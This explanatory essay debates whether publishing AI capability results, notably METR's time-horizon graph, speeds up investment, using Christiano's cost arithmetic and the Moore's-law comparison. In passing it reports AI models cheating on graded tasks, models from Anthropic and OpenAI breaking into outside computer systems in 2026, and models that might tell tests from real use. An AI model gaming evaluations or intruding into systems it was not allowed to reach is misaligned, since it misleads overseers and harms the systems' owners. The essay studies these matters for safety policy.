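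Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new one. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all came out after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, so the products that bring in money arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning he announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence because a large index was adding the stock that day and funds tracking it had to buy, but investors clearly did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

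Rivalry is the main reason to expect such pauses to stay small. A laboratory that stops alone can lose customers to a competitor whose model may be no safer. For this reason, a proposal that Fudan University summarises would have well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, with verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

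The delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow AI, since a rival can take its customers and release a comparable model a few weeks later. Amodei's proposed law would remove much of that disadvantage within the United States by making every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that if such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

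## Whether publishing capability results speeds up investment

Many of the best-known capability evaluations come from people who think advanced AI could be dangerous. They publish results partly to persuade governments and the public to prepare for it, but investors and rival laboratories read the same results. Since at least 2023, people in this community have disagreed about whether publishing does more to prepare society for powerful AI or to speed up its arrival.

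### Christiano's case for publishing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped start ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. At the team's request, Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that telling people what models can and can't do reduces the risk from AI, even if it attracts more investment. He was willing to share test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and some details of agent design. An agent is software that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps, for example by running code.

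Christiano's estimate of the downside starts by supposing that publication leads companies to improve their agents, which puts AI progress a day ahead of where it would have been. Some of those improvements are easy ones that companies would have made later anyway, once more money had arrived. Making them early leaves fewer for later, so progress then is slower. He guesses that this slowdown offsets half a day of the acceleration.

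He also thinks a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments respond more as AI becomes more capable. If r is the number of days that come back and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now, then

net cost = 1 − r · v

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the cost is zero. Christiano is sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9 for agents, and the result depends heavily on which value is right.

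| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

A negative cost means that the acceleration leaves society better off. The top row matters most for compute, because Christiano puts r "well below 0" in a footnote for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute, so speeding them up now also speeds up later progress. The value of −0.5 is only illustrative, but it raises the cost from zero to two days.

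Chip purchases could belong in either part of the table. Christiano points out that a laboratory that buys all the available processors gets a quick boost, then has to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more. The purchase uses up an easy gain, so r is positive. If the same demand persuades chipmakers to build factories sooner, r is negative. Anthropic's multi-year capacity contracts help suppliers decide how much to build, so they look more like spending that speeds up factory building than anything companies were buying in 2023.

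Christiano's estimate of the benefits is a separate guess. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. For example, a laboratory that underestimates its own model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. He puts the benefits of sharing information at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If he overestimated the benefits by a factor of two and underestimated the harm by the same factor, the ratio would still be 1.25 to 2.5. But he calls the figure a "wild guess", and he doesn't measure the benefits or the harm in his essay.

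He gives several reasons to think the harm from publishing is small. Many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could, so exciting a few more would add little. People who build models know more than outsiders about what the models can do, so they learn less from a published result. Researchers also tend to discover the same ideas independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had found that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

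### How his premises have aged

Christiano worried that companies might spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, leaving cheap improvements that someone could suddenly exploit. Companies no longer neglect agents. Anthropic's coding agent brought in much of the company's new revenue in 2026, and Sequoia has advised founders to build products around agents that work for long periods.

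Progress was fast after the investment came, as he expected. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months (about tenfold growth a year), compared with every 7.6 months (about threefold) before 2024. The post predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

In Christiano's arithmetic, a slowdown of that kind would later offset the earlier speedup. It had not shown up at Anthropic by October 2026, when METR found that progress there was still much faster than a year earlier. The offset could still exist undetected, because progress might have been even faster if companies had neglected agents for longer.

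His view that agents would be unusually safe has held up less well. He reasoned that an agent such as AutoGPT, an early example, takes steps that a person would approve of, and that nobody has to train it toward a measurable goal that it could learn to cheat on. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious cheating appeared. Since then, laboratories have trained models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. METR (2026) notes that any such task can serve as a training environment, which makes it hard to write tests that don't overestimate how well models do real work. METR's staff now check test runs for cheating, and in 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside computer systems.

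A METR researcher, writing when models could do tasks that take people a couple of hours, said that more capable agents had misbehaved slightly less than expected. That was probably before the break-ins. Christiano's argument depends only partly on agents being safe, since he said he would be unsure whether to speed up or slow down progress on agents even if they had no bearing on safety. But without the premise that agents are safe, he loses his reason for thinking that speeding up that progress might be good in itself.

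The premise that later days are worth more has held up well. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement saying that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier and asking the US government to help develop them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the statement in his newsletter. Few people inside the industry were asking for this in 2023.

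This success weakens the case for taking the same risk now. Christiano could treat the loss of a day in 2023 as minor because more valuable days lay ahead. If the dangerous period is close, a day of acceleration in 2026 takes away one of those days and leaves less time to recover any of it.

He also seems to have underestimated how much more money excitement could attract. In 2023 he thought the people pushing AI forward were already running into steeply diminishing returns. He may have been right that each extra dollar buys less progress, but OpenAI's compute budget has since reached about $50 billion a year.

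### Total spending and the comparison with Moore's law

An evaluation researcher who regretted writing one of the tasks in METR's test suite argued in 2026 that METR's time-horizon graph probably increases the danger from AI, because a famous forecast can make itself come true. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and "Moore's law" became a pace that the whole industry tried to match. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in a 1992 talk that the curve depended on human activity and on what people in the industry believed was possible, so it did not feel like a physical law to them. In 2000 Moore called it a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company invests to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind.

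In AI, the mechanism would work through purchases of compute. Larkfield, the hypothetical laboratory, has a model with an eight-hour time horizon. If the graph's trend continues, the leading model will reach 16 hours in about four months. Larkfield's managers assume that rivals will keep to this schedule, so they buy more compute to match it. Rivals do the same for the same reason. The horizon reaches 16 hours on time, and everyone becomes more confident in the graph.

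The researcher's main evidence is an essay in which Sequoia uses METR's data to argue for betting on agents, along with press coverage citing the graph as evidence that AI spending is not a bubble. The researcher thinks other firms probably followed, because venture capitalists tend to copy one another.

One objection is that METR's graph came too late to have had this effect. METR published it on March 19, 2025, when every model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already on sale. The objection is right about the trend METR first described, which went back to 2019. It also fits the later acceleration, because the faster growth calculated in *METR Time Horizons* had begun by 2024. If the graph only gave companies a target to keep up with, that would also not explain why they exceeded it.

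Companies had also planned much of the spending before METR published the graph. By then, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to raise their 2025 capital expenditure by roughly $60 billion to $65 billion, and they added about $50 billion more by late October. The graph could at most have influenced the later increase, and cloud companies have mainly attributed their spending to customer demand.

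A scaling law predicts what results a laboratory will get from a given amount of compute, but people still decide how much to buy. The worry is that they will buy more after seeing the graph. The same commenter overlooked this decision in claiming that scaling laws resemble laws of physics because they don't depend on anyone's will.

Claims that the METR graph raised total spending are plausible but poorly supported. In *How to game the METR plot*, the writer suspects from many anecdotes that the graph has influenced significant investment decisions, but admits to not having been "in any boardrooms". In an article republished by The Star, Kevin Roose of The New York Times goes further, describing hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory", but he doesn't name a company that sized a purchase this way.

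Even if the graph affected investors, the effect might be small compared with the industry's budget. If investors had put an extra $10 billion into AI in a year because of the graph, that would be about 1.3% of the $770 billion that the big cloud and internet companies expect to spend in 2026. But it would be a fifth of OpenAI's compute budget, so it could matter a good deal if most of it went to one laboratory.

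The measure shown on a graph may affect how impressed investors are. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compared models' average success rates on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Opus 4.5 scored only nine points higher than o3, but its time horizon was roughly three times as long. Both measures are valid, but they grow differently because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread out so that steady gains in the success rate produce exponential growth in the horizon. An investor who saw only the success rates could reasonably have concluded that progress was slow.

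### Three tests of whether the graph steers laboratories

A different complaint is that the graph directs effort toward the wrong abilities, whether or not it increases total investment. In an online discussion, one participant called METR's measure nearly the last benchmark that laboratories should optimise, because it rewards models for acting independently over long periods on tasks relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build still better ones.

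The METR researcher who had commented on misbehavior answered that the world would look different if investment in self-improvement were the graph's main effect. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models act more independently, and business deals would depend on time horizons. Leaked or published company roadmaps would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

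There is no public sign of companies asking METR for such advice. They give METR free computing credits in exchange for help with testing, according to Roose's article in The Star, and Anthropic has let it study internal data. METR did have some expertise to offer, having tuned its own agent software until the software beat many commercial products on METR's tests, according to a forum commenter. But the tuning brought less improvement than waiting six months for the laboratories to train better models, so a laboratory would have had little reason to ask.

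Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, now works at OpenAI, and comments on *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* criticise the move. One commenter argues that a measure of self-improvement from the graph's original author would help OpenAI raise money and keep stronger models for its own use. Another agrees that the work will advance AI, but mainly because Kwa's presence could increase the focus on self-improvement among OpenAI's staff, which this commenter thinks is not strong now. The first commenter is worried about total spending and the second about its direction. Neither has evidence from inside the company.

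Business deals don't seem to depend on time horizons either. The public accounts of Anthropic's customer contracts mention discounts, minimum spending and usage, but not METR's graph. PitchBook's comparison of coding models used SWE-bench Pro and market share. A buyer choosing between two coding agents would usually learn more by trying both.

The evidence on roadmaps is less clear. Sequoia has published dates for reaching a day, a year and a century of work, but it is an investor and doesn't train models. Naam reported that OpenAI measures time horizons on its own internal work. Its managers could use them as targets, but no laboratory is publicly known to have set itself a target on METR's graph. The graph would be an awkward target because METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, whereas a chip company can measure its transistors. The METR researcher thinks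 that Moore's law probably sped up the chip industry because companies could plan for the next generation of chips, and that planning around time horizons is much harder.

The three tests would detect only an effect that dominated all others. They also leave out investors, so all three could favour METR even if the graph helped laboratories to raise more money.

Laboratories might train for METR's tasks without adopting its numbers as goals. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. Solving one more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. According to METR's published descriptions, many of these tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, so a laboratory could train its models on similar ones.

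The writer doesn't accuse anyone of doing so for the sake of the graph. OpenAI had openly trained its coding models for those skills, presumably because customers and its own researchers wanted them. An employee of a laboratory likewise wrote that the company cares about long tasks and AI research, but that METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it", though an employee has an interest in saying so. According to Roose's article, OpenAI and Anthropic fought to outdo each other's scores. But a model that can work for a full day would be valuable to both companies even if METR had never existed, so the graph probably had little influence on which skills they trained for.

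### METR's attempts to limit hype

The way METR presented its results suggests that it took the objection seriously. The researcher who proposed the tests said that METR did not colour the models on the graph by company, did not publish a leaderboard, kept many tasks private and discussed the risks in several parts of the original paper. METR kept the tasks private largely to protect the test from leaked answers. Without a ranking, the graph draws attention to the trend more than to the winner, but anyone can still compare two companies' numbers.

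METR has also published evidence that makes AI look less capable, so its work does not only encourage investment. In January 2026 a main author of the original paper set out its limitations, including the many ways in which the tasks differ from real work. In March METR published an analysis of how its modelling choices affect time horizons, as well as its study of test-passing code that maintainers would reject. Roose notes that sceptics seized on METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, as proof that the enthusiasm for coding tools was mostly hype.

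The researcher mentioned stronger measures, such as releasing numbers less often, making a worse benchmark or seeking less publicity. None seemed appealing at the time, though that could change. Delaying results would do little to keep information from laboratories, which test their models privately before anyone else sees them, but it would keep outsiders, including investors, uninformed for longer.

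METR's study of Anthropic gave the public the size of the speed-up but little about its causes, which Anthropic redacted. Christiano, by contrast, had wanted evaluators to share details of agent design as well as results. If Anthropic was right that the details would help other developers, publishing them would have sped up rivals directly. The published figure gives rivals no method to copy, but it may still convince them that using AI to do AI research is worth more investment.

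### What outsiders learn from the results

The METR researcher argues that publishing results informs the public of what laboratories already think. Companies believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, but most of the public doesn't believe in it. Publishing also gives people who talk to policymakers something concrete to show them.

Capability results have reached investors more reliably than legislators. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an introduction to an interview with METR's head, Beth Barnes, reports that Silicon Valley is "abuzz with these numbers" while policymakers remain largely unaware of them. The critic who compared the graph with Moore's law thinks this imbalance is the problem. In the critic's view, the results help companies, investors and suppliers more than the public, because people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it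 can do, even if they are about six months out of date.

Even specialists seem to need capability measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee, describes how the writer's forecasts from January 14, 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later. If someone with that job can be so wrong, a legislator who has used a chatbot is unlikely to have an accurate picture. The measurements didn't shape every influential forecast, however. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, said that its writers had formed their views before METR's graph came out.

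The benefits Christiano describes depend on the information being accurate. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived, that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample, and that the graph became popular because it gave "a sheen of rigor" to a story people already believed. A misleading graph would do less to inform governments but could still attract investment. METR has since added longer tasks, but it found them hard to build and even harder to score.

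To be useful, better information also has to change what somebody does. Supporters of benchmarks argue that a law restricting AI needs a defined trigger, and that politicians who doubt AI will matter might agree to rules that take effect only if a test result proves them wrong. Such a result can convince doubtful investors just as well. A sceptic on another forum replied that no test result would ever cause alarm, only an obvious disaster or change in ability. In the sceptic's view, benchmarks give companies a target, a way to measure progress and a way to attract investors.

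By 2026, supporters of publishing results had some evidence for their view. METR's findings let outsiders question whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and the laws Amodei proposed would also rely on thresholds. Those laws do not yet exist, so for now the results are more immediately useful to investors than to regulators.

The evaluation researcher who regrets working on general capability tests proposes measuring things that imply a specific change in how companies develop AI. One example, which METR already works on, is monitorability, or how easily people can tell what a model is doing and why. A developer that scored badly would know to make its model easier to oversee, and a venture capitalist would have little reason to cite the result in an essay about where to invest.
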